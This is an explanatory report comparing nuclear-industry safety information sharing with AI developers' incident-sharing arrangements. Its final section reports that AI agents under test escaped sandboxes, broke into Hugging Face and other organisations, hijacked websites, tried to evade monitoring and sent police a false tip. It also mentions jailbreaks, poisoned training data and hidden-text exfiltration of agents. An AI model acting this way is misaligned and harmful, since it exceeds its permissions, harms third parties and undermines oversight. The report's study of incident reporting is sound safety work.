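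Hausman found that unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious NRC enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure fell after plants were sold, although many people had feared that the new owners would cut corners. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, whom she cites, found that electricity generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales. Hausman suggests that owners who could sell power at market prices lost more money when a reactor shut down, so they improved management and maintenance.

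The safety improvement is less certain than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Their result still doesn't support the fear that the sales made plants more dangerous, but it weakens the claim that profit made them safer. Hausman published a comment on their paper.

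Even the original result depends on the regulator. Hausman argues that owners would have less reason to be careful if the NRC could not shut down unsafe plants, or if a plant was about to close for good. She also warns that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she assumed that it rises and falls with the smaller events she counted.

### Can anyone isolate the effect of INPO or WANO?

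Hausman's study does not isolate INPO's effect, and neither do the trends that the industry and the NRC publish. The sold and unsold reactors all belonged to INPO throughout, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Comparing the years before and after 1979 does not isolate the effect either, because the NRC's reforms began at about the same time.

WANO's reviews offer a better test of whether the associations improve safety, because they reached plants at different times. The first pilot review was at Paks in Hungary in 1992. Half of the world's plants had hosted a review by early 2000, and all had by 2010. Researchers could compare changes in scrams at newly reviewed plants with changes at plants still waiting for a review. But plants asked for these reviews, so the best-managed ones may have volunteered first.

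A fall in scrams also wouldn't show which part of a review had helped. Wahlström and colleagues note that reviewers typically rely on their own experience rather than an explicit model of what makes a plant perform well. Review results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether plants improved most in the areas the reviewers had criticised.

For now, the case that INPO makes plants safer rests mainly on the work it does. Its warnings and inspections have probably prevented some failures, but we still don't know how much of the improvement since 1980 is due to them rather than to regulation or the desire to keep reactors running.

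### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, where a stuck valve had foreshadowed the Three Mile Island accident, found a hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through a cracked tube in the lid. The water contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, the water would have poured out of the reactor, and the plant would have depended on its emergency pumps to prevent a meltdown.

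The industry already knew that leaking acid could corrode reactor lids and that this kind of tube could crack. In 1987, leaking acid had corroded metal on reactor lids at Turkey Point in Florida and Salem in New Jersey, and the following year the NRC told plants to have a programme for finding such leaks. In 1991, a French plant, Bugey, found a leaking crack in the same kind of tube. In early 2001, Oconee in South Carolina, which had reactors from the same supplier as Davis-Besse, found cracks that could have made a tube break off.

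Davis-Besse had its own warning signs. Rust and acid repeatedly clogged the filters of its radiation monitors, and acid deposits fouled the air coolers. During the 2000 refuelling, staff photographed rust-coloured deposits flowing down from the lid, but they did not clean the lid completely before restarting the reactor. The company had also repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings in the structure around it, which would have made the lid easier to inspect and clean.

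After Oconee, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their tubes by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for its next planned refuelling. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the reactor, but let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced this decision. FirstEnergy had also given the NRC misleading information about its past inspections, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

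The public cannot tell whether INPO's teams noticed the deposits. The corrosion probably went on for at least four years, and INPO usually inspected plants every two years, so it very likely inspected this one while the hole was growing. Its teams could not have seen the lid while the reactor was running, but they could have asked why the filters kept clogging. The regulator did no better. GAO found in 2004 that the NRC had considered Davis-Besse a good performer, which made its inspectors less likely to question what the plant told them.

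### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the power grid, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site. The water disabled nearly all the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for a wave of about 6 metres. The four worst-affected reactors stood 10 metres above the sea, and the water reached about 15 metres.

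| Year | Event or warning | Lesson for Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Seawater from a leaking pipe flooded a backup generator at Fukushima Daiichi | Generators in basements are vulnerable to water |
| 1999 | A storm flooded the Blayais plant in France and disabled safety equipment | One flood can disable several safety systems at once |
| 2002 | A Japanese government research body said a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off the coast | The planned wave might be much too low |
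| 2004 | The Indian Ocean tsunami flooded seawater pumps at the Madras plant in India | A tsunami can disable a plant's cooling |
| 2006 | A study group of regulators and operators considered a 14-metre wave at one of the Fukushima reactors | The reactor could lose all its power |
| 2008 | TEPCO calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site | The water could rise well above the reactors' ground level |

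TEPCO had thus received the general lesson from other plants and a specific figure from its own staff. The flood at Madras had helped prompt the 2006 study. But TEPCO's managers doubted the assumption behind the 15.7-metre estimate because they knew of no such earthquake off Fukushima itself. In 2008 they asked a civil engineering society to study the question further, and took no major protective measures while they waited. TEPCO did not give the regulator the estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

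The delay was partly due to scientific uncertainty, but in 2012 TEPCO admitted it had also feared that new safety measures would alarm the public and lead to demands to close the plant. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed both the regulator and the company. But the courts acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence, finding that the evidence that a large tsunami might strike had not been strong enough to require them to shut the plant.

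A sea wall might not have been ready by 2011 even if TEPCO had started one in 2008. But TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or moved some batteries and generators uphill in much less time. At Tokai 2, further down the coast, another company responded to a local government's 2007 tsunami estimate by building a higher wall around the pumps that cooled its backup generators. The work was unfinished when the tsunami came, and one of the three pumps flooded. The other two kept working, and the operator cooled the reactor safely.

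When the Fukushima accident happened, WANO's reviews did not yet cover a plant's design basis, so a team could have found the plant's maintenance and training excellent without asking how high a tsunami it was designed to withstand.

Davis-Besse had a programme for finding acid leaks but did not carry it out properly, whereas TEPCO, which ran Fukushima, never turned the warning it had into a programme. A visiting inspector can catch a failure like Davis-Besse's by checking whether staff have done what they promised. Preventing one like TEPCO's requires someone with the authority to set a deadline for a decision while experts still disagree.

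### Counting small events to judge the risk of large ones

Engineers have a sound reason for tracking small events. Most accidents begin with a trigger, such as a scram or a power cut, after which several safeguards also fail. The estimated frequency of core damage adds up all these possibilities:

**Core damage frequency = sum, over all triggers, of (frequency of the trigger × chance that the safeguards then fail)**

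Fewer triggering events and more reliable equipment both reduce the estimated frequency of core damage. The Nuclear Energy Institute used the NRC's risk models of six kinds of reactor to compare the effects of current failure rates with those of rates from the early 1990s. On average, the estimated frequency of core damage was 4.3 times lower with the current rates. For one type of Westinghouse reactor, it fell from about once in 10,000 years to once in 69,000.

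These models assume that the plant complies fully with the rules and its licence. Davis-Besse did not, because its operator had failed to find and repair the leak. The Fukushima plant could meet its approved flood protection standard and still be in great danger, because the standard was too low.

A large risk that nobody has recognised can outweigh all the improvement in the measured ones. Suppose a plant has 7 scrams a year, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance of leading to core damage. It also faces an unrecognised risk of a flood that would happen about once in 1,000 years and would certainly destroy the core. If scrams fall by 93 percent, to one every two years, the total risk of core damage falls by only about 11 percent.

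The lack of another American meltdown also doesn't show whether the associations make plants safer. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1980. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage every year, the chance of no accident in that time would be about 64 percent. At 1 in 69,000, it would be 94 percent, so a clean record is likely at either level of risk.

In its review of trends for 2004, the NRC acknowledged that its indicators track known conditions and have limits. The average number of significant events at American reactors has been close to zero since the late 1990s, a period that includes Davis-Besse. The NRC later estimated that the condition of Davis-Besse's reactor had raised the chance of core damage to about 6 in 1,000. Only four events between 1990 and 2012, including this one, exceeded the agency's 1 in 1,000 threshold for a "significant precursor".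 *Unacceptable Risk* (Public Interest Network, 2012) cites these four events as evidence against nuclear power.

The NRC's public ratings used to distinguish between plants better than they do now. The agency based many of the rating thresholds on the industry's performance in 1997 and 1998. About three quarters of reactors were in the top category in the first year of the current system, and all of them were by the end of 2019, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute.

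Small incidents can reveal more when people study their causes instead of just counting them. Blandford and May, in a paper for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, argue that minor incidents may foreshadow larger accidents. The clogged filters at Davis-Besse would not have affected its scram rate, but an engineer who asked where the rust was coming from might have found the hole. INPO and WANO could also track how long plants take to act on serious warnings. By March 2011, TEPCO had gone almost three years without deciding how to act on its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate.

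## What do AI companies share with one another now?

Six large AI developers share information about attacks on their models and about the models' weaknesses and dangerous capabilities, under a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) arranged in March 2025. Outsiders know little about what the companies exchange. The US government has also set up a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. Neither the agreement nor the clearinghouse requires a company to tell others when its own model misbehaves. A coalition of technology companies has proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would require this, but the proposal is still a draft and several leading developers have not joined the coalition.

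| Arrangement | Members | What they share | Duty to share | Who receives it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMF agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Weaknesses in models, threats to them, dangerous capabilities | None | The other members | Running since March 2025 |
| Sharing about model copying | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signs that competitors are copying their models | None known | One another, through the FMF | Under way by April 2026 |
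| SAFE | Open to AI developers, companies that use AI, cloud providers, researchers and others | Break-ins and leaks by AI systems, and some near misses | Yes, for those that join | The exchange, the organisations affected and later the public | Draft, published August 2026 |
| Government AI-ISAC | Not settled | Threats to AI security | Not settled | Probably AI companies, infrastructure companies and government | Planned since July 2025 |
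| Gold Eagle | AI developers and infrastructure companies, which the White House has not named | Software flaws that AI finds | None | Federal agencies, software makers and operators | Launched July 2026 |
| OpenAI–Anthropic testing deal | The two companies | Access to each other's commercial models | By contract, if they sign | Each other | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

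OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the FMF in 2023. At first it arranged briefings on findings that members had already published. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what else the companies could tell one another, and then every member signed. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

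- Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model, such as a jailbreak or "poisoned" training data that an attacker has planted to change its behaviour.
- Threats are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers might be, how they work and the threat indicators they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

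Members may use what they receive only for nine listed purposes, which include testing models, detecting threats and improving safeguards. For example, if one member finds a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, the others may try it on their own models, train them to resist it and watch for it in users' messages. They may not use the material to make their models better at chemistry in general.

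This limit is harder to apply to capabilities. A company that warns competitors that its next model can run a cyberattack unaided also reveals how advanced its research is, and competitors would find it hard to disregard that when planning their own research. Companies therefore have more reason to share jailbreaks than early news of a dangerous capability. The FMF says its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained publicly how they work.

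In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and better safety protocols. The Forum also drew on the agreement to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as biology questions that could come from a student or a terrorist. In May, the Forum said the sharing had led to concrete improvements at member companies, but did not describe them.

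The FMF has not published the agreement's text, the number of items exchanged or who contributed them. It also has not said what happens to a member that breaks the rules or receives information without sharing any. By contrast, the government's free feed of threat indicators has public yearly totals, which an inspector general audits. A member that shares nothing may be easier to spot among six companies than among the thousands in FS-ISAC, unless the FMF hides where each item came from.

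### Does the agreement cover a model's own misbehaviour?

The FMF agreement probably covers some incident information. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's server, its developer could report this as a capability of concern, a category that includes cyberattacks and autonomy. But that category is about what a model can do. Competitors would also want to know why the model did this without being asked, and why the staff watching the test didn't notice. The FMF's public descriptions don't clearly provide for sharing either explanation.

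It is less clear whether the FMF's agreement covers deception by a model. The FMF's definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses that affect a model's "intended functionality", and a model that falsely tells users it has tested their software has such a weakness. But all the FMF's examples involve somebody attacking the model or trying to get around its safeguards. The FMF lists loss of control among the risks that AI may pose, though it has not said whether any member has used the agreement to describe its own model's misconduct.

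Many companies that could benefit from the shared information are also outside the agreement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that xAI and Nvidia signed a White House safety commitment alongside four FMF members in September 2026. Neither company was on the FMF's membership list in May, nor was any Chinese developer. The FMF plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI developers.

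### Sharing about copied models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also used the FMF to protect their models from copying. Distillation (training a new model on an existing one's answers) is often much cheaper than starting from scratch. Companies legitimately distill their own models, but the three developers are trying to detect competitors, especially in China, that distill theirs without permission. *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, an April 2026 Bloomberg story carried by Hindustan Times, reported this mainly from unnamed sources, though OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part. Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment.

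The companies have unusually good reasons to share information about distillation attempts. A competitor that OpenAI blocks could start copying Anthropic's model instead, so each company benefits from the others' warnings. Reporting an attempt is also not very embarrassing. Unauthorised distillation also costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year, according to an estimate by US officials that one of Bloomberg's sources described.

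The developers also argue that copied models may lack safeguards, such as those against helping someone make a pathogen. That would bring the work against copying closer to the FMF's purpose, although the FMF's public descriptions of the agreement don't mention distillation. The commercial motive makes co-operation legally riskier. Sharing the signs of copying resembles ordinary sharing of threat information, but jointly refusing to serve a particular competitor could look like a boycott. Because the three companies have a commercial reason to co-operate against copying, their co-operation doesn't show that they would be equally open about their own failures.

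### SAFE, a proposal for reporting agents' failures

In July 2026, days after an OpenAI agent broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, the chipmaker Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition to develop shared security tools. On 4 August the Linux Foundation, an open-source software non-profit that now runs the alliance, published the alliance's draft for SAFE and asked for comments. According to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote the draft. Several of these companies sell security products.

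According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, companies that joined SAFE would have to report when an AI system gets into or exploits another organisation's system without permission, when confidential information leaks, and when an AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. The draft says that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so a company would have to report an incident even if its model had treated the situation as a simulation.

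Suppose a developer learns on Monday 1 March that an agent under test has entered a hospital supplier's server and copied customer records. If the deadlines run from that day, the developer would have to:

- tell the supplier as soon as possible;
- warn customers whose data may have leaked within 72 hours, by Thursday 4 March;
- send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, by Friday 5 March;
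- publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, by 31 March;
- report on its repairs within 90 days, by 30 May.

This is a demanding timetable. INPO gives nuclear plants longer to record even their most urgent events, and it does not publish the results. However, Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft as making the public report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", which a cautious lawyer could interpret broadly to justify withholding information.

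The developer would also have to keep records of the agent's prompts, its commands to other software, its permissions and its credentials. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can monitor everything the model does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators could use these records to find out which control failed. SAFE would then look for failures that recur across companies and recommend fixes, perhaps with ready-made tests and detection rules.

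Near misses may be the most useful reports. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Infosecurity Magazine (*NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*) that when an agent uses access it should not have had, there is often no patch to issue or flaw to list in a public catalogue. An agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents would learn from the attempt. Near misses are also the cases a company could most easily keep to itself.

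### Who would run SAFE, and who would be protected?

The draft proposes independent governance, so that no single company or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". The alliance modelled SAFE on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, but has left out two features that persuade pilots to report: a neutral public body that receives the reports, and limited immunity for the people who send them.

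SAFE offers no safe harbour. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a short critique of the draft, notes that under the draft "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and that the records a company keeps for SAFE could also help someone who sues it. This may change little after a serious break-in, since American companies generally have to preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit. It could matter much more for near misses, where nobody has sued and the company might otherwise have deleted its logs. The 2015 Act would probably cover only part of what SAFE asks for.

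Nvidia's deputy security chief, Julien Soriano, was more confident. He told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security teams routinely share information about attackers, but SAFE asks them to describe how their own company's system attacked someone else.

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot who once reported his own accidental airspace violation to NASA's system, argues in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE should keep reports confidential but normally publish the lessons. He says the company involved should not decide alone whether publication is safe, because it could treat embarrassment as a safety risk. He also wants international public bodies to help define what counts as an incident before the founding members' categories become fixed.

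A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that air traffic controllers can see that a plane is in the wrong place without the pilot's help, but an AI company may hold the only evidence of what its model did. An AI company may also risk nothing by staying silent, whereas a pilot risks punishment. Accascina agreed but said SAFE would at least provide a common record, which doesn't exist now.

### Which developers back SAFE?

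By October 2026 the alliance's website listed more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), the site did not list Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. In the open letter that led to the alliance, OpenAI and Google had asked the White House to support open-source AI, but signing it did not commit them to reporting incidents. Even companies in the alliance have not necessarily agreed to follow SAFE.

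At a conference in Prague, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, faced questions about whether the alliance was merely symbolic. He said hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them and admitted that some would always ask whether sharing was good for their business. He also said Nvidia wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" about new AI laws. The chemical industry had similar reasons for starting Responsible Care.

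SAFE still seems to be a draft. In September, *AI security has to be built in the open*, on the Open Secure AI Alliance's site, presented it as a request for comments. The alliance has not announced a start date or a list of companies that have promised to report.

### The government's plan for an AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a new ISAC for AI security. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's national cyber director. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

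There has been no public sign that the AI information-sharing center has launched. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, told reporters that a memo setting out several options for it was still moving through the government and that he knew of no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reported that officials wanted to balance government and industry leadership and avoid duplicating what private companies already had.

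CISA's position has also become less certain. It is part of Homeland Security and so the natural home for the centre, but Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* that it was absent from the task force in November. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure companies without CISA. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that the task force that same month discussed national standards under which AI developers would share information about cybersecurity. If the task force goes ahead with the standards, an AI-ISAC may look less urgent, or they may give it a clearer role.

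A private body already uses the name AI-ISAC, but it is not the centre that the Action Plan describes. It is based at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, with the International Association of Certified ISAOs (information sharing organisations). AI-ISAC (2023) announced its launch in December 2023, a year and a half before the government's plan, and announced a launch again in October 2025.

### Is a new centre necessary?

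IT-ISAC, the existing centre for the information technology industry, argues against a separate ISAC for AI in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It says that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or malicious software. Its members already discuss AI threats in dedicated forums, and the National Council of ISACs passes warnings between sectors. Each ISAC knows what its own sector needs, and the government could already give these centres any information it has about AI threats.

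IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, because a new centre might compete with it for members and attention. Its argument is still convincing for attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A bank that receives a well-written phishing email needs the address of the fake page it links to, whether a person or a model wrote the text, and FS-ISAC can already supply that address.

The argument is weaker for flaws in AI systems themselves. Suppose hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same AI agent, and its developer finds that hidden text on a web page can make the agent send private files to outsiders. An AI-ISAC could warn every sector at once and would have staff who understood the flaw. The existing centres could also pass on the warning, but only if the developer told one of them, and a developer may not belong to any.

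Another obstacle is that AI lacks the legal status of critical infrastructure, which the government had already given to the sectors where the first ISACs formed. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a report that urged the government to give AI that status and put CISA in charge, which would give the industry access to federal services and resources. That would make an AI-ISAC more stable, though MS-ISAC's recent history shows that federal support can end.

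Andersen said in February that the government wanted to get the centre right so that the industry would not later set up "a separate, parallel group". By then the FMF's members had been sharing information for almost a year, and the SAFE draft followed six months later. An AI-ISAC would now have to persuade companies to join another body, or connect the existing ones.

### Gold Eagle

New AI models can find flaws in software much faster than people can repair them. Several companies may find the same flaw while attackers with similar models look for it too. An executive order in June 2026 called for AI developers and essential services to co-ordinate their work on these flaws, and on 14 July the White House announced the result, Gold Eagle.

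Two AI developers and a bank, each using a model, might find the same flaw in a free program that thousands of companies rely on. Gold Eagle is meant to merge their reports, check that the flaw is real and decide how urgently it needs fixing. Engineers from industry and government would then work on the repair together, according to a White House official cited in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). This could help volunteers who maintain free software and have no time to sort through hundreds of machine-written reports.

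The Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage the clearinghouse, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a law firm's guide. It passes confirmed flaws to software makers through a Carnegie Mellon University platform that CISA already uses for this purpose. Companies take part voluntarily. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that the White House would not name the companies, but its cyber director told Reuters that they included developers of open-source AI models. The law firm warned that participants still need to consider how the law treats liability and confidentiality. These questions will matter more if Congress lets the 2015 Act expire.

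Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI finds in other software. A developer whose agent broke out of a test could use it to report the software flaw that the agent exploited, but the clearinghouse has no evident role in investigating why the agent looked for one.

### Testing one another's models

The largest developers have also begun to work together directly. In September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been collaborating on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

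OpenAI and Anthropic were also negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models*. Each would use the other's models through the interface business customers use, look for dangerous or unexpected behaviour, and keep none of the other's data. Under the FMF agreement, a company learns about a competitor's problem only if the competitor chooses to share it. With mutual testing, it could find the problem itself, somewhat as INPO's inspectors do at a nuclear plant. But the deal would cover only models already on sale, so neither company could use it to examine an unreleased model of the other's that had misbehaved in a test.

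## What did the AI agent incidents of 2026 show about reporting?

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI announced its role a day after discovering it. That announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three break-ins. But many other incidents became public weeks or months late. California officials also concluded that their state's reporting law did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

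### The Hugging Face attack, date by date

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack. It turned off some safeguards and ran the models as agents that could act for long periods without supervision. They worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to their test. Most of these dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

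| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training get onto the internet without permission | One OpenAI team, which sees some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity during a hacking test | On-call staff, who advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's security staff, who tell the software's developer about the flaw the next day |
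| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion itself |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public and law enforcement |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its tests with the attack | Hugging Face, which OpenAI tells on 20 July |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved | The public |

The agents had taken control of the service on 26 June, nine days before responders noticed. OpenAI then repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the agents were back online the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders of the July response had not known the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Metropolitan Edison had a similar problem before the Three Mile Island accident, when reports from other plants took months to reach the people who trained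 its operators.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack by AI agents, but Hugging Face could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. A few threat indicators were enough to link the two companies' investigations. But Hugging Face's announcement had not included the server name, and OpenAI did not know it had anything to compare until its own alarm went off.

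OpenAI's first public statement gave only preliminary findings. Fortune (2026) reported three days later that AI executives were demanding more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) added that its models had entered four accounts on four other services, and it was notifying the services' owners. The technical report came out five weeks after the first statement.

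Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate review on the same day as the technical report. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, OpenAI limited their review to activity between 26 June and 13 July. They also agreed not to examine the company's safeguards or how well it had responded, so they could study the agents' behaviour but not why OpenAI had let the tests continue.

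### How Anthropic learned from OpenAI's disclosure

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests and stopped all such tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. It began notifying the organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude had broken into real systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, where Claude obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything, so without the review these break-ins might never have been discovered.

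OpenAI's agents had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw. In Anthropic's case, the company and an outside testing company had misunderstood each other and left the internet connection open, while Anthropic's instructions told Claude that there was no connection. Anthropic could check whether its own tests were sealed without knowing exactly how OpenAI's agents had escaped. It only needed a reason to check, and OpenAI's short first statement provided one. INPO's tentative event records give other plants the same kind of early warning.

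Anthropic credited OpenAI's public announcement and did not mention the FMF agreement, which both companies had signed. If OpenAI had warned other developers in late May, when one of its teams first saw agents on the internet without permission, Anthropic could have started looking about eight weeks earlier. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April.

Anthropic also had its reputation to consider. It stressed that it had found the incidents itself and that its newest model had stopped after identifying the target as real. The review is still useful, but this emphasis suggests that a company may be more willing to disclose its failures after a competitor has disclosed worse ones.

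### Incidents that came out late

Other incidents took much longer to become public. Mission Local reported the German case below, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes the Canadian and Philadelphia cases.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic |
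| Agents hijack a German website | May | September | Reuters, which linked them to OpenAI |
| Agents try to hack a Canadian government website | 28 May and 9 June | By 10 October | Transluce, a research lab |
| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | By 10 October | Anthropic |

Transluce said the failed Canadian attempts resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. The Philadelphia police website marked the false tip as spam, so it never reached the police. Neither case did much harm, but both gave other developers something to check for. CNA reported that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

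Late disclosure can result from late discovery rather than a cover-up. Late discovery accounted for most of the delay at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic took up to about three months to discover its incidents, but less than a week to publish them. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended and published the next day. Reporting deadlines generally start when a company learns of an incident, so they do little to speed up discovery. A company that monitors its tests poorly may never find any incidents to report.

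### What do "tens of thousands" of incidents include?

In September, Mills reported in the Axios article *Scoop* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents. Her unnamed sources said the cases included attempts to get around safeguards, escape sandboxes, hijack websites and avoid monitoring. The attempts, some of them successful, happened both in the real world and in internal tests, including tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused real harm.

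The total is therefore a poor measure of danger. In one set of tests, for example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs, but the tasks could not be solved any other way. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a small percentage produces a large number of cases.

Suppose a company runs 500,000 tests and its monitoring flags 20,000 of them. In 15,000 of those, the testers had set out to provoke the model. In another 4,900, the model tried to get around a restriction and failed. In 98 it succeeded but stayed inside the company's own systems, and in 2 it broke into somebody else's. The company needs to call the owners of those two systems immediately and investigate the 98 internal cases soon afterwards. If it handled all 20,000 in the order they arrived, the two urgent cases could wait for weeks.

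The total also depends on what counts as one incident. According to Mission Local, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which recorded more than 17,000 separate actions. That could be counted as one incident, 700 or 17,000. Anthropic counted its six runs as three incidents because four had hit the same target. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether to record a recurring failure as one incident or many.

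Sorting incidents by actual harm alone would miss important warnings. When OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 27 June, nobody had found any harm to another company, and staff let the test continue. A better system would also consider how far the agents had got and what was still stopping them from going further. OpenAI is now writing severity levels that specify which behaviour staff must escalate, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised communication between agents.

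### What did the law require?

Three sets of rules require developers of advanced AI models to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

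| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury after a model escapes control or somebody steals or tampers with it; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | The same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
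| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
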